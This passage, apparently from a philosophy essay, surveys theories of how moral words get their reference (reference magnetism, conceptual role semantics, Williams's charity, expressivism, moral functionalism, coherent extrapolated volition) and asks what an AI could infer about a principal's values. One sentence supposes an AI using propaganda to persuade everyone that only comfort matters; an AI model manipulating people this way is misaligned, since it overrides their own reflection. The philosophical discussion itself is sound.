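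He applies the argument to beliefs and desires too. Suppose we know what a woman would do in response to any evidence, and we want to work out what she believes and wants. An interpretation gives each possible world a probability, which is how likely she thinks it is, and a score, which is how much she wants it. The interpretation fits her behaviour if she always does what has the highest expected score. Take two possible worlds in which she sees and does exactly the same things, but people she never meets flourish in one and suffer in the other. To use invented numbers, a sensible interpretation might give the flourishing world a probability of 0.9 and a score of 10, and the suffering world a probability of 0.1 and a score of −10. The expected score is 8. If we swap the two pairs of numbers, the interpretation says she is confident that strangers are suffering and is glad about it. The expected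 score is still 8, so this interpretation fits her behaviour just as well. An AI that tried to infer a principal's values from behaviour alone would have the same problem.

Lewis therefore adds principles of charity, which favour interpretations on which people have attitudes that would be reasonable given the lives they have led. A preference for natural properties is one part of charity. It lets us say that someone wants a long life, rather than a long life if they were not born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were. It would not rule out the malicious interpretation, though, because suffering is presumably about as natural as flourishing. To rule it out, we need the rest of charity, which relies on our own view of what is reasonable to want.

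Some scholars doubt that Lewis held this theory of reference. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, argues that it does not fit what Lewis wrote about meaning elsewhere and was never his considered view, though Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree. Either way, this is the version later philosophers applied to moral words.

### How to measure naturalness

On the traditional account, some properties are perfectly natural, probably including the mass and charge of particles. Every other property can be defined using these and logical words such as "and", "or" and "not". Properties with shorter definitions are more natural. Mokriski (2020), in *The Eligibility of Rule Utilitarianism*, adds that a property is less natural if its definition has a complicated structure or brings together unrelated things.

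Nobody can write out the full definition of "green" in terms of physics, let alone that of "good". Mokriski thinks we can still compare how natural properties are by looking at their definitions in ordinary language. We would get the full definition by replacing each word in the ordinary one with its own full definition, so a property with a long and arbitrary definition in English will usually have a long and arbitrary one in physics. This works only if the ordinary words stand for properties that are about equally natural. It would fail for people who had a single word for "green or circular" and needed a long phrase for "green".

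A common objection is that a property such as being a person has no finite definition in terms of particles. Endlessly many arrangements of particles would make up a person, and if we can only list them, the definition of every interesting property is infinitely long, so we cannot compare definitions by length. Theodore Sider replies in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) that many of these properties have finite definitions in terms of function, or what a thing does instead of what it is made of.

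Sider also gives naturalness a different role. In his version, some other theory, perhaps Boyd's or a form of descriptivism, determines which candidates a word might refer to, and naturalness then selects among them. Kawczyński calls this kind of magnetism "metametasemantic" because it works one level above an account of what reference is. Sider's version explains how there can be words for unnatural properties, such as "fashionable". It also lets someone accept both magnetism and causal regulation, and use naturalness only where several properties regulate a word.

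### An invented example with numbers

The following figures are made up, but they show how the balance works. Suppose that we give each candidate a score:

score = fit − *w* × length

Fit is how many of 100 typical uses of a word would be correct if the word referred to that candidate. Length is the number of basic terms in its definition. The weight *w* is the gain in fit needed to offset one extra term.

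Suppose people on Earth use "wrong" in a way that matches property A in 95 cases out of 100 and property B in 88. A is full of exceptions and has a length of 40, while B has a length of 5. People on another planet use their word "wrong" a little differently. Their use matches another complicated property, A*, in 95 cases out of 100 and B in 85. A* also has a length of 40.

| Weight *w* | A on Earth | B on Earth | A* on the other planet | B on the other planet |
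|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91 | 87.5 | 91 | 84.5 |
| 0.25 | 85 | 86.75 | 85 | 83.75 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 86.5 | 83 | 83.5 |

With a weight of 0.3, "wrong" refers to B on both planets, even though each planet has a candidate that fits its own use better. The two peoples are talking about the same thing, and each is mistaken about some of it. So magnetism can keep a word's referent the same when its use varies. With a weight of 0.1, "wrong" refers to A on one planet and A* on the other, and many of the two peoples' apparent disagreements are not real. For weights from 0.2 to about 0.286, "wrong" refers to B on Earth but not on the other planet.

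Nothing about how either people uses "wrong" determines the weight of naturalness. They could not settle it by agreeing on a number, because Putnam would point out that the words of their agreement need interpreting too. Words whose referents are not in doubt set some limits. People sometimes call fool's gold "gold", so the property of being gold or fool's gold may fit their use slightly better than being gold does. Yet "gold" refers only to gold, so the weight cannot be zero. It can't be enormous either, or "fashionable" would refer to something in physics. The range between these limits is wide, and an AI that knew everything about how people use "wrong" might still not know whether the word refers to A or to B.

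### Why value words might be especially stable

Mark van Roojen (2006) was among the first to use magnetism to explain how communities with different moral views could still disagree about the same subject. On this view, if one property that roughly fits both communities' use of a moral word is much more natural than the others, both communities refer to it. He also suggested that naturalness might be relative to a field of inquiry, so that a property could mark an important division in ethics but not in physics.

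Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) began from a contrast between words like "tall" and words like "permissible". If people on some island called a man "tall" only when he was over two metres, we would conclude that their word means something slightly different from ours, and nobody would need to be wrong. But if they called it "permissible" to cheat foreigners, most of us would think that they disagree with us and that at least one side is mistaken. Dunaway and McPherson say that central normative words are semantically stable, meaning that they keep their referent across differences in use that would change the referent of many ordinary descriptive words.

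Dunaway and McPherson argue that a moral realist should use a single theory of reference to explain why the reference of "tall" shifts easily and that of "permissible" does not, and that magnetism can do this. There is a height property for every centimetre, and none stands out as more natural than its neighbours, so a small change in how people use "tall" changes what it refers to. If one of the properties that "permissible" might refer to does stand out, the word keeps referring to it through small changes in use. This explanation is attractive because it needs no special rule for ethics. Lewis had independent reasons for magnetism. But the explanation does require the standout property to exist. For readers who doubt that it does, Dunaway and McPherson also offer an explanation of why the reference of moral words would seem stable even if it were not.

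More than one property may also stand out. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Timothy Williamson's remark that the evaluative attitudes of two groups might pick out two different properties, each natural enough for the purpose. The groups could then still genuinely disagree about whose distinction was more natural, but they would not be disagreeing about what is good.

### Whether anything moral is natural enough

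Every moral property that a scientist could study looks very complicated compared with charge or mass. Mokriski replies that the same is true of being green or being a person. The relevant comparison is between a property and its rivals for the same word, and green is much more natural than grue.

The reply works less well against serious rivals than against contrived ones. For example, the candidates for "wellbeing" might be pleasure, getting what one wants, and a cluster of goods like Boyd's that includes friendship. Pleasure seems to need the shortest definition. If naturalness has enough weight, "wellbeing" might refer to pleasure even if people firmly insist that a life of pleasant delusions is bad. A defender of Boyd could respond with Sider's point about functional definitions. "Whatever goods sustain one another in human life" is quite short, and if those goods do sustain one another,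 the cluster plays a causal role, as a natural property should. The case for counting friendship as part of wellbeing would then depend partly on psychology, as Boyd thought, and partly on how much a property's cohesion counts toward its naturalness.

Non-naturalists such as Moore avoid the comparison with physics altogether. They hold that goodness is a simple property that has no effects and that no science studies. It is hard to see how a word could refer to such a property. One difficulty is that there is always a rival candidate that can be described scientifically. If we described every possible good thing completely in scientific terms and joined the descriptions with "or", the resulting property would belong to exactly the things that are good, so goodness could never fit people's use of the word better than this property does.

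Suikkanen argues that magnetism solves this problem because it does not require the referent to cause anything. If goodness is simple, it has no definition in other terms, and the things that have it are alike in a basic way. Neither is true of the long scientific property. A just distribution of the world's resources and Mary's helping her elderly aunt with the shopping are both good, but they have almost nothing in common under a scientific description. So "good" would refer to the simple property. The word "natural" is confusing here, because a property outside the natural sciences can be perfectly natural in Lewis's sense, so Suikkanen uses "elite" for Lewis's sense.

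Magnetism still cannot explain why "good" refers to goodness and not to wrongness, because goodness, rightness and wrongness would all be equally simple. Suikkanen suggests that truisms connecting moral words could explain this, for example that rights impose duties, or that courageous people are more likely than cowards to do what is right. If each word has a unique place in the network of truisms, only one assignment of these properties to the words will make all the truisms true. He leaves open whether each word does have a unique place.

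He claims only that if magnetism is correct and such properties exist, people can refer to them. That seems right, but the account would be little help to an AI looking for the referent. Goodness would leave no trace in what people do or say, so the AI could learn about it only by moral reflection. Magnetism would not guide that reflection either. As Mokriski notes, if moral properties are basic, they are perfectly natural whichever acts turn out to have them, so their naturalness gives no moral theory an advantage over another.

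### Whose list of basic properties counts

The length of a definition depends on which terms are basic. Suppose someone restates the invented example in a new vocabulary, where defining A takes 5 terms and defining B takes 40. A then scores better than B at any weight, even though nobody has changed how they use "wrong". The score is meaningful only if one list of basic terms is the right one.

Lewis holds that properties are natural independently of our interests, and he thinks we could never interpret anyone unless an objective difference between natural and unnatural properties already existed. Kawczyński reviews several critics of this view. Hartry Field and Mark Wilson complain that without a rigorous definition of naturalness, the theory relies on intuitions that vary from person to person. Scott Soames suspects that the theory is circular because it identifies natural properties as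 the ones that attract reference and also uses their naturalness to explain why they attract it. This charge seems unfair, since Lewis ties naturalness to resemblance and causal power, which have nothing to do with language. His argument does show that some candidates must be better than others before we start interpreting, but not that physics makes them better, which is doubtful for "wellbeing".

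Dunaway and McPherson treat degrees of naturalness as basic facts that need no definition. This avoids measuring naturalness by counting terms, but Mokriski objects that rival theorists will then each judge their own favoured property more natural, with nothing to make them converge. Van Roojen's suggestion brings a similar risk. If each field of inquiry has its own standard of naturalness, two communities with different moral traditions may have different standards, and magnetism would no longer guarantee that their moral words refer to the same thing.

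An AI whose concepts differed from ours might have a short expression for something that takes us a page to describe. If the world determines which properties are basic, at most one of the two vocabularies gives the right lengths of definitions, and it could be the AI's. Natural latents are one proposal for structure that both we and the AI would recognise.

### Simplicity as a guide to moral truth

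If "wrong" tends to refer to simpler properties, then simpler moral theories are more likely to be true. Mokriski (2020), in *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth*, argues that naturalists who adopt magnetism have to accept this. This conclusion favours theories with a single principle, such as utilitarianism, over theories with many independent duties.

Mokriski's paper on rule utilitarianism compares act utilitarianism with W. D. Ross's pluralism. Act utilitarianism holds that an act is permissible if it leads to at least as much overall wellbeing as any alternative. This definition is very short, but it fits our judgements badly, since it permits murder whenever murder would produce the most wellbeing. Ross's pluralism fits them far better. It recognises many duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and leaves us to judge which matters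 most in each case. Mokriski tries to write out the property that "permissible" would refer to if Ross were right. The definition must list every constraint and every exception to each one. It must also specify how much good is enough, which goods count, how much each one weighs, and how far we may favour our friends, and it must give extra weight to people who are badly off or deserving. Each weight could just as well have been slightly higher or lower, so the definition is arbitrary as well as long.

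His compromise is rule utilitarianism, which says that an act is permissible if it accords with the rules that would produce the greatest expected overall wellbeing if people generally accepted them. This definition is only a little longer than that of act utilitarianism. Yet a society whose members accepted rules against killing and promise-breaking, and felt free to put their children first, would probably do better than one whose members calculated the best outcome each time. The complicated exceptions therefore follow from facts about people and do not have to be part of the definition.

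Critics can say that this gets the right rules for the wrong reasons. Most people think that breaking a promise is wrong in itself, not because a rule against it is useful. Mokriski answers that people also expect morality to have some unifying explanation, and that science has often explained familiar things in surprising ways. But this answer relies heavily on naturalness to make up for each mismatch with what people believe, and nobody knows how much mismatch it can make up for.

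A convinced pluralist could equally well argue in the opposite direction. If we are surer that promises matter in themselves than we are of any theory of reference, we should conclude that magnetism is false, or that naturalness has little influence on what words refer to. Mokriski warns that, where a community is evenly split over some duty, use alone would then not settle what "permissible" refers to, and there would be no fact about who was right. Some people would accept that for the hardest moral questions. A pluralist could instead define the permissible as whatever an idealised person's moral outlook would allow. That definition is equally short whatever the outlook contains, so Ross's list of duties would no longer count against pluralism.

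Even if naturalness has substantial weight, Mokriski does not expect every community to refer to the same thing. People who had always been committed act utilitarians would use "permissible" so differently from us that their word would probably refer to the act utilitarian's property. He suggests in a footnote that this might not follow if that property cannot guide people's actions in the way the referent of "permissible" must. That restriction would come from the word's role in guiding action rather than from fit or naturalness.

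## The view that practical role fixes what value words refer to

If "permissible" has to refer to something that can guide people's actions, perhaps the word gets its referent from its role in guiding action. Boyd explained why moral judgements motivate people by appealing to human sympathy, which another kind of mind might lack. Other philosophers think that a word without this motivating force would not be a value word. Some of them hold that "ought" gets its referent from its role in deciding what to do, and "wrong" from its role in blaming people. Expressivists agree that this practical role gives value words their meaning, but conclude that there is no referent to look for.

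The idea comes from conceptual role semantics. Chrisman's *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics* describes this approach as explaining what words mean by the roles they play in our practice of talking about the world and what to do in it. For example, people who understand "and" infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and they infer each of those from the combined sentence. These inferences are reliable only if an "and" sentence is true exactly when both its parts are true. So the inferences fix what "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence, without anyone having to point at a sample.

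### From judgement to intention

Wedgwood (2001), in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, applies this to words whose role is to lead to decisions. He starts with "better", as in "all things considered, *x* is a better thing for me to do now than *y*". Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, sets out the rule that governs it:

Accepting that *x* is a better thing for me to do than *y* commits me to intending to do *x* rather than *y*, if I do either.

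"Commits" means that if it is rational to accept the judgement, it is also rational to have the intention. Someone who judges it better to visit a sick friend than to watch a film, and still intends to watch the film, is not being rational. To understand "better" is to be disposed to follow this rule without needing a further reason.

To get from the rule to a referent, Wedgwood assumes that intentions, like beliefs, can be correct or mistaken. "Better" then refers to the relation between acts that makes the rule valid and complete. The rule is valid if, whenever *x* stands in that relation to *y*, intending to do *x* rather than *y* is correct and the opposite intention is a mistake. It is complete if intending to do *x* rather than *y* is correct only when the relation holds.

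Suppose watching the film is more comfortable than visiting the friend, but intending to watch it would be a mistake. Then "better" cannot refer to being more comfortable, because the rule would lead someone from a true judgement to a mistaken intention. It also cannot refer to saving a life without making anyone worse off. That might make the rule valid, but not complete, since it can be correct to prefer one act to another when no lives are at stake. The only relation that makes the rule both valid and complete is the one that holds exactly when it is correct to prefer *x* to *y*.

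This view makes mistakes about value easy to explain. A person who thinks the more comfortable option is always better can follow the rule as well as anyone else. Their word therefore refers to the same relation, but they are wrong about which acts stand in it. However, an AI would have to know which intentions are correct to identify those acts, and it can learn only which intentions people have by watching them decide.

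Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, reply that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". If understanding "better" takes no more than following the rule, they see no reason to assign the word a normative property. If understanding it takes more, the account presupposes that the speaker already understands normative notions.

Sinclair turns this worry into a dilemma. Someone could follow Wedgwood's rule perfectly while calling options better at random. If the rule alone fixes the referent, it seems strange that this person's word should refer to a definite relation in the world. If something else helps to fix it, two people could master the same concept and yet refer to different things, which Sinclair finds implausible. An externalist might accept this, since Oscar and his duplicate understood "water" equally well but referred to different liquids.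 Wedgwood cannot, because he claims that the role is enough to determine what the word refers to. The comparison with logical words does not help him either, because, as Sinclair points out, the rules for a word like "not" give it a meaning without connecting it to any property in the world.

### Interpreting people as reasonable

Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, gives a more general reason why practical role should determine reference. He starts from radical interpretation, the theory that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes best sense of how they are disposed to act, given what they have experienced. Consistency alone does not exclude absurd interpretations, such as one on which a person has no opinions or wishes about anything outside a small bubble of space around them, wants a saucer of mud for its own sake, or does not care what happens to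 them on future Tuesdays. Like Lewis, Williams uses charity to exclude these, but he defines it more precisely, holding that the correct interpretation is the one on which the person responds best to good reasons.

He then assumes that a person's word has the role of "wrong" if judging an act wrong makes them blame whoever did it, unless they think there was an excuse, and judging that it is not wrong stops them from blaming anyone for it. For example, Sally blames Harry for cheating in his exams because she judges that this was wrong, but she does not blame him for voting tactically because she judges that this was not wrong.

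The question is which property, *F*, Sally attributes to the cheating and denies of the tactical voting. Williams answers it with assumptions about when blame is reasonable:

1. A reasonable person who judges that an unexcused act is wrong will blame the person who did it, directly and without further argument. No other property has this effect on a reasonable person unless anything that has it must be wrong. So whatever is *F* must be wrong.
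2. A reasonable person who judges that an act is not wrong will not blame anyone for it. Judging that the act lacks some other property does not have this effect unless every wrong act must have that property. So whatever is wrong must be *F*.

It follows that an act is *F* if and only if it is wrong. To show how this excludes other candidates, Williams supposes that Immanuel Kant was right that an act is wrong when it violates the categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. The first condition excludes the property of failing to produce the most pleasure, because an act can have that property without violating the imperative. Self-interested deceit meets the first condition if it is always wrong, but it fails the second, because an act can be wrong without involving deceit.

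Williams also assumes that nothing else about Sally's use of the word outweighs the need to make her blame reasonable. If so, her word refers to wrongness. Her moral opinions play no part in the argument, so it also applies to anyone else whose word has the same role.

It applies even if Sally is a utilitarian and thinks an act is wrong when it fails to produce the most pleasure. Suppose she reached this view by considering many cases and arguing about them with people she trusts. If her word "wrong" referred to failing to produce the most pleasure, more of her beliefs would be true, but she would be blaming people for something that does not in itself deserve blame. Williams thinks it is better to interpret her as reasonable and mistaken.

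Suzy, by contrast, moves straight from "this does not produce the most pleasure" to "this is wrong". She has no reason for this step and would never give it up. No interpretation makes both the step and her blame reasonable, so Williams accepts that her word "wrong" does not definitely refer to wrongness.

The same distinction applies to the principal who equates wellbeing with comfort. Suppose the role of "wellbeing" is to pick out what we want for people for their own sake when we care about them. If it is reasonable to want friendship for people in this way, the principal's word "wellbeing" covers friendship, provided that they came to their theory as Sally came to hers. If they treat comfort as Suzy treats pleasure, there may be no fact about whether they asked for comfort or for wellbeing. The AI could not tell whether the principal was like Sally or like Suzy from a record of which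 lives they called good. It would have to find out how they came to equate wellbeing with comfort and what could change their mind.

People with appalling values are harder to interpret. Williams imagines Sarpek, a Klingon from the warrior species in *Star Trek*, who cares about honour and blames Theresa for an act of kindness. If his upbringing gave him good reason to think kindness wrong, and therefore to blame her, his word refers to wrongness just as Sally's does. If his judgement and his blame are both unreasonable, he may be more like Suzy. Moral philosophers disagree about which description is right, so they will also disagree about what Sarpek is talking about.

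Williams's account does not require wrongness to be especially natural. Against Dunaway and McPherson's magnetism, he argues that a community of egoists might use "wrong" for failing to maximise one's own interests, and that this property could be as natural as wrongness because economists need it. On his view, naturalness matters only for words we use to generalise, such as "green", because it is reasonable to expect the next emerald to be green but not to expect it to be grue.

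### Selecting a property or projecting an opinion

Williams says that readers can replace the Kantian assumption with whatever they think wrongness is, and the argument will still work. This helps explain how people who disagree can share a referent, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to find out what the referent is. Two AIs could have the same record of everything Sally has said and done, and neither might misread it, but one could have Kantian assumptions about blame and the other utilitarian ones. When Sally says that it is right to kill one innocent person to save many, the Kantian AI would conclude that her claim is false, and the utilitarian AI would conclude that it is true.

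Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, make this point with an example of four people from isolated communities. All four use a word "N" as we use "right", to guide their decisions and feelings. Anne applies it to selfless charity, Beth to wanton cruelty, Chris to satisfying his current whims, and Doug to eating pizza. Doug can say that all four refer to the same property, but he will say it has to do with pizza, and the others will think he is projecting his own goals onto them. Schroeter and Schroeter argue that a referent should help to explain how a person thinks and should set a standard that has some basis in that person's own practice. They doubt that any single property could do this for all four.

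Williams could reply that Doug's interpretation is false because there is no good reason to organise a life around pizza. If there are facts about what people have reason to do, this reply seems fair, and practical role does select a property. But Doug would give the same reply to Anne. An AI whose sense of what is reasonable had gone wrong in training would be in Doug's position, and it would not discover the mistake by studying human speech.

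A word can also guide action even if that role doesn't determine what it refers to. Schroeter and Schroeter imagine a glutton who lives for pizza. The word "pizza" guides nearly all his decisions, but it refers to flat bread with cheese and tomato, and he would still call that pizza if he lost his appetite for it. By contrast, if someone began to call different acts right when their priorities changed, this would suggest that practical role mattered more to their use of "right" than any fixed test for applying it. An AI could check which pattern "wellbeing" follows by asking whether a principal who no longer wanted comfort for their children would still call that comfort wellbeing.

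### Expressing a commitment instead of describing

Schroeter and Schroeter also ask why a word with this role should refer to anything. They invent a predicate, "is B", with the rule that you should blame someone for an act if you judge that it is B, and not if you judge that it isn't. This is the rule Williams gives for "wrong", but it seems to make "is B" a way of expressing blame, much as "ouch" expresses pain without referring to a property.

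Expressivists think that something like this is true of moral words in general. Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), held that an act is wrong if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry. This is close to Williams's link between wrongness and blame. But Gibbard added that to call a feeling rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. So on his view, someone who says "cheating is wrong" commits themselves to norms for guilt and anger, and an investigator who asks what property "wrong" stands for has misunderstood what the speaker is doing.

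The view has three advantages. It explains, without relying on sympathy, why moral judgements move people. It explains why a question about what is good can stay open even when all the facts are known. It also explains how people can disagree when their value words have no shared referent. If one person is for eating meat, another is against it, and each wants the other to change, they disagree whatever their words are connected to. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who devised Moral Twin Earth, hold a version on which moral judgements are genuine beliefs that commit a person to what ought to be so but do not describe how things are.

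Expressivism faces a difficulty about logic called the Frege–Geach problem. Someone who says "If stealing is wrong, then getting your little brother to steal is wrong" is not condemning stealing. Yet if they also accept that stealing is wrong, they must accept that getting their brother to steal is wrong. An expressivist can say that the "if" sentence rules out condemning theft while tolerating getting one's brother to do it, so someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion has attitudes that conflict. Critics doubt that this conflict is the same kind of inconsistency as believing a contradiction, and philosophers have not settled the question.

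Another difficulty is that people treat moral questions as if there were something to find out. They collect evidence, accept testimony, revise their views about particular cases and look for general principles, as they do with "gold". Schroeter and Schroeter think that these habits, unlike the link with blame, are good reason to think that "wrong" at least purports to refer. Simon Blackburn, who calls his position quasi-realism, answers that an expressivist can earn the right to talk this way. On his view, to say "I might be wrong about cruelty" is to acknowledge that one's attitudes could improve, and to say "it is true that cruelty is wrong" is only to condemn cruelty again. In the same undemanding sense, "wrong" applies to wrong acts, but no one can learn from this which acts are wrong.

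In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard goes further and argues that anyone who plans for every possible situation is committed to there being some natural property that makes an act the thing to do. But one can say which property it is only by settling how to live. If he is right, an AI could learn from observation what people are committed to and predict what they would say about any case. If it then said what wellbeing really consists in, it would be taking a side. It could still tell the principal that they were wrong to leave out friendship, but it would be disagreeing with them about what to want for people, not just reporting what their word had meant all along.

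Expressivists usually contrast moral words with ordinary descriptive ones, while neopragmatists treat all words in the same way. *Neopragmatism* (Gert 2023) sets aside questions about what puzzling properties are and looks at how people use the words for them. A neopragmatist can then explain why reference shifts more easily for some words than for others. We use "water" to keep track of a liquid whose hidden nature explains how it behaves, so if the lakes held a different liquid, the word would have a different referent. We use "red" to sort things by how they look, so a community that also calls some orange things "red" has changed what the word applies to. But we use "wrong" to make demands on one another, including on people whose demands differ from ours, and the word would be useless for this if it referred to whatever each community already condemned. When we say that another community's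 word refers to wrongness, we are just translating it as "wrong", the word we use in the same way.

So neopragmatism can explain why "wrong" keeps its meaning without supposing that a highly natural property attracts the word. It also gives an AI less information about what to search for. If magnetism is right, the referent is likely to be simple, whereas an AI learns from a good translation only that a foreign word means "wrong".

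### An interpreter that does not blame

An AI that has never blamed anyone, and has no tendency to, could still recognise a word for wrongness, because Williams defines the role by what a judgement causes, which an outsider can observe. The AI would look for a word that people apply before they become angry, reproach someone or stop trusting them. "Disgusting" also precedes hostile reactions, but excuses would help the AI tell the two words apart. People stop blaming a driver when they learn that he swerved to avoid a child, but they are still disgusted by rotten meat after learning that nobody left it out on purpose.

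It is much harder to observe when blame is reasonable. The AI could learn to predict blame, but people sometimes blame others unfairly, so on Williams's view "wrong" does not refer to whatever people blame. The AI could say that the word refers to whatever deserves blame, which is true but does not help it judge a new case. It would do better to study how people argue about blame and learn from the corrections they accept. But people also accept bad corrections out of loyalty or under pressure, and the AI would need some standard of its own to tell these from good ones.

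Lacking the emotion might not matter much in itself. A person who never feels jealous can often tell when a friend's jealousy is unreasonable. But that person already shares most of the friend's sense of what matters, such as what friends owe one another and what counts as a betrayal. An AI would need to acquire a similar sense, from its designers or the people it studied, before Williams's theory could help it work out which acts are wrong.

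## The view that value words refer to whatever fits an idealised description

Williams's theory requires an AI to have its own sense of what is reasonable. In idealised descriptivism, the standard comes from the people who use the word, which refers to whatever fits the description they would reach on reflection. If a principal equates wellbeing with comfort but would include friendship after enough thought, then their word "wellbeing" already refers to something that includes friendship.

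### Moral functionalism

In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) start from "folk morality", the collection of platitudes that people rely on when they argue about right and wrong. Some platitudes connect moral words with ordinary descriptions, for example that killing is typically wrong. Some connect moral words with one another, for example that it is always permissible to do what is best. Others connect moral beliefs with behaviour, for example that people who come to believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. Moral functionalism is the view that each moral word refers to whatever property fills its place in this network of platitudes.

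These platitudes explain moral words by means of other moral words, which looks circular. A technique that Lewis developed for theoretical terms in science removes the circle. Suppose that folk morality had only two moral words and made only three claims: friendship is good, doing the most good is always right, and people tend to do what they believe is right. We can replace the moral words with variables:

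There are properties *X* and *Y* such that friendship has *X*, doing whatever produces the most *X* always has *Y*, and people tend to do what they believe has *Y*.

An act is right if it has the property in *Y*'s place, and this definition contains no moral words. Many pairs of properties would satisfy such a short theory, but the real one has far more clauses. If *T*(*M*₁, …, *M*ₙ) is the whole of folk morality, with all its moral words listed in the brackets, then:

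*y* is right if and only if there are properties *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ such that *y* has *x*ᵢ and *T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) is true, where *x*ᵢ is the variable that replaced "right".

Present-day folk morality contains prejudices and contradictions, so Jackson and Pettit apply the definition to "mature folk morality", the theory people will converge on once they have dealt with them. The properties need only roughly fit this theory. Similarly, when physicists split the atom, they dropped the requirement that atoms be indivisible but went on talking about atoms.

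The main argument for the view is that it explains how philosophers argue. Critics of utilitarianism object that it permits punishing the innocent, demands too much, and is impossible to live by. If utilitarians convinced everyone that these objections failed on reflection, they would have nothing left to show. No experiment could settle whether utilitarianism was true, though a survey could measure its popularity. Boyd also expects what people say to become roughly true of the referent, but he requires the referent to help bring this about, which moral functionalism does not.

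### How a description can leave the referent to the world

Kripke's examples seemed to show that people's descriptions are too thin or too inaccurate to determine what their words refer to. Two-dimensional semantics, which Jackson, Lewis and David Chalmers have all defended in a general form, gives descriptivists a reply. Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, illustrates it with a table for "water":

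| | When we talk about a world with H2O in its lakes | When we talk about a world with XYZ in its lakes |
|---|---|---|
| If our own world has H2O in its lakes | H2O | H2O |
| If our own world has XYZ in its lakes | XYZ | XYZ |

Each row is a way our own world might turn out to be, and each column is a world we might merely imagine. Our world has H2O in its lakes, so the top row applies, and "water" refers to H2O even when we imagine lakes full of XYZ. This is the rigidity that Kripke and Putnam described. The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, gives the referent of "water" in each world for the people who live there. It corresponds roughly to the description "the clear liquid in our lakes", which fixes the referent as whatever liquid fits it in the speakers' world. Someone in 1750 could therefore have known the diagonal without any chemistry.

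Descriptivists can therefore accept what Putnam said about Twin Earth. Oscar and his duplicate have identical minds but refer to different liquids, because both follow the rule in the table and their surroundings match different rows. The same account works for the name "Gödel" if the rule is that it refers to the man at the start of the chain of speakers. Jackson and Pettit note that philosophers disagree about whether this is a kind of descriptivism or a rival to it.

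The claim that speakers always know such rules without investigation is much more controversial, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) explains. Few people could state a rule for "water" that covered every case. A defender can reply that people show they know the rule by how they judge cases that are described fully enough. An AI might find a principal's rule for "wellbeing" similarly, by working out how the principal would judge many lives after learning all the facts about them. The principal's theory about comfort would be only one piece of evidence.

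### Which reflection counts

On this view, "right" would refer to whatever plays the rightness role in mature folk morality. Robinson (2008), in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, asks what makes a folk morality mature. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson had defined mature folk morality as the one people will reach through debate and critical reflection, or would reach if they kept at it. But debate can end badly. If an AI used clever propaganda to persuade everyone that only comfort mattered, and people then stopped arguing, "wellbeing" would not come to refer to comfort.

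Jackson could reply that only a debate that goes as it should can produce mature folk morality. But "should" is a value word, so the definition would again depend on the kind of word it was meant to explain. Robinson thinks Jackson needs to say which constraints on reflection count and show that people are already committed to them. Jackson admits that the details of critical reflection are much debated.

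Even an agreed method of reflection might not determine what people mean now. Robinson compares someone who grants that reflection might correct their moral views to a writer who says in a preface that some claims in the book are surely false. The writer still stands by every claim, and the person may still regard euthanasia as wrong by their very concept of wrongness. By contrast, someone who believes that nothing can burn under water is wrong, since magnesium can, but they are still talking about water because the word refers to a natural kind. Robinson doubts that anything comparable keeps moral words referring to one property while people's moral theories change. If goodness were a cluster of properties, as Boyd proposes, something would keep the reference fixed, but then causes would determine much of what idealised descriptivism leaves to reflection.

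Reflection may also lead different people to different theories. If it does, Jackson says, "right" would mean right for one moral community or another. Robinson objects that nobody knows which community they would end up in, so two people arguing about euthanasia could not tell whether they were really disagreeing. Jackson and Pettit accept that some moral disputes might be merely verbal, but reply that every theory of moral language has to allow for this.

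### Extrapolating what people want

An idealised description can also serve as an AI's goal. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested that an AI treat its programmers' statements as fallible evidence about its goal, and in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he proposed an idealised description as the goal for a future superintelligence. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition" is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A principal who asks for comfort may likewise be asking for something they would not choose if they knew the relevant facts.

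The AI would aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. For example, suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he really hates Steve, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If an AI could look inside Fred's mind and predict that he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred, it should conclude that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

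Yudkowsky lists three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy:

- spread, when the result is unpredictable
- muddle, when a person's wishes contradict one another
- distance, when the person as they are now would find the result hard to understand

The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed. It would weigh the strength and clarity of those wishes as well as the number of people who held them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should call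 a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky's proposal describes what people would want, whereas Jackson's theory concerns what they would believe about right and wrong, and these can differ. Even after learning everything relevant, a principal might want only comfort for people, so their volition would leave out friendship. Their word "wellbeing" could still cover friendship if mature folk morality counted it as part of wellbeing.

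Yudkowsky adds that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes as they would wish, so that Fred's own ideals determine which changes count as improvements. This partly answers Robinson's worry about reflection, but someone still has to write the first version of the procedure. Yudkowsky points out that calling a program an extrapolation of Fred's volition does not make it one. The program might model Fred being replaced by a potted plant and interpret the waving of the plant's leaves.

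### Ku's algorithm
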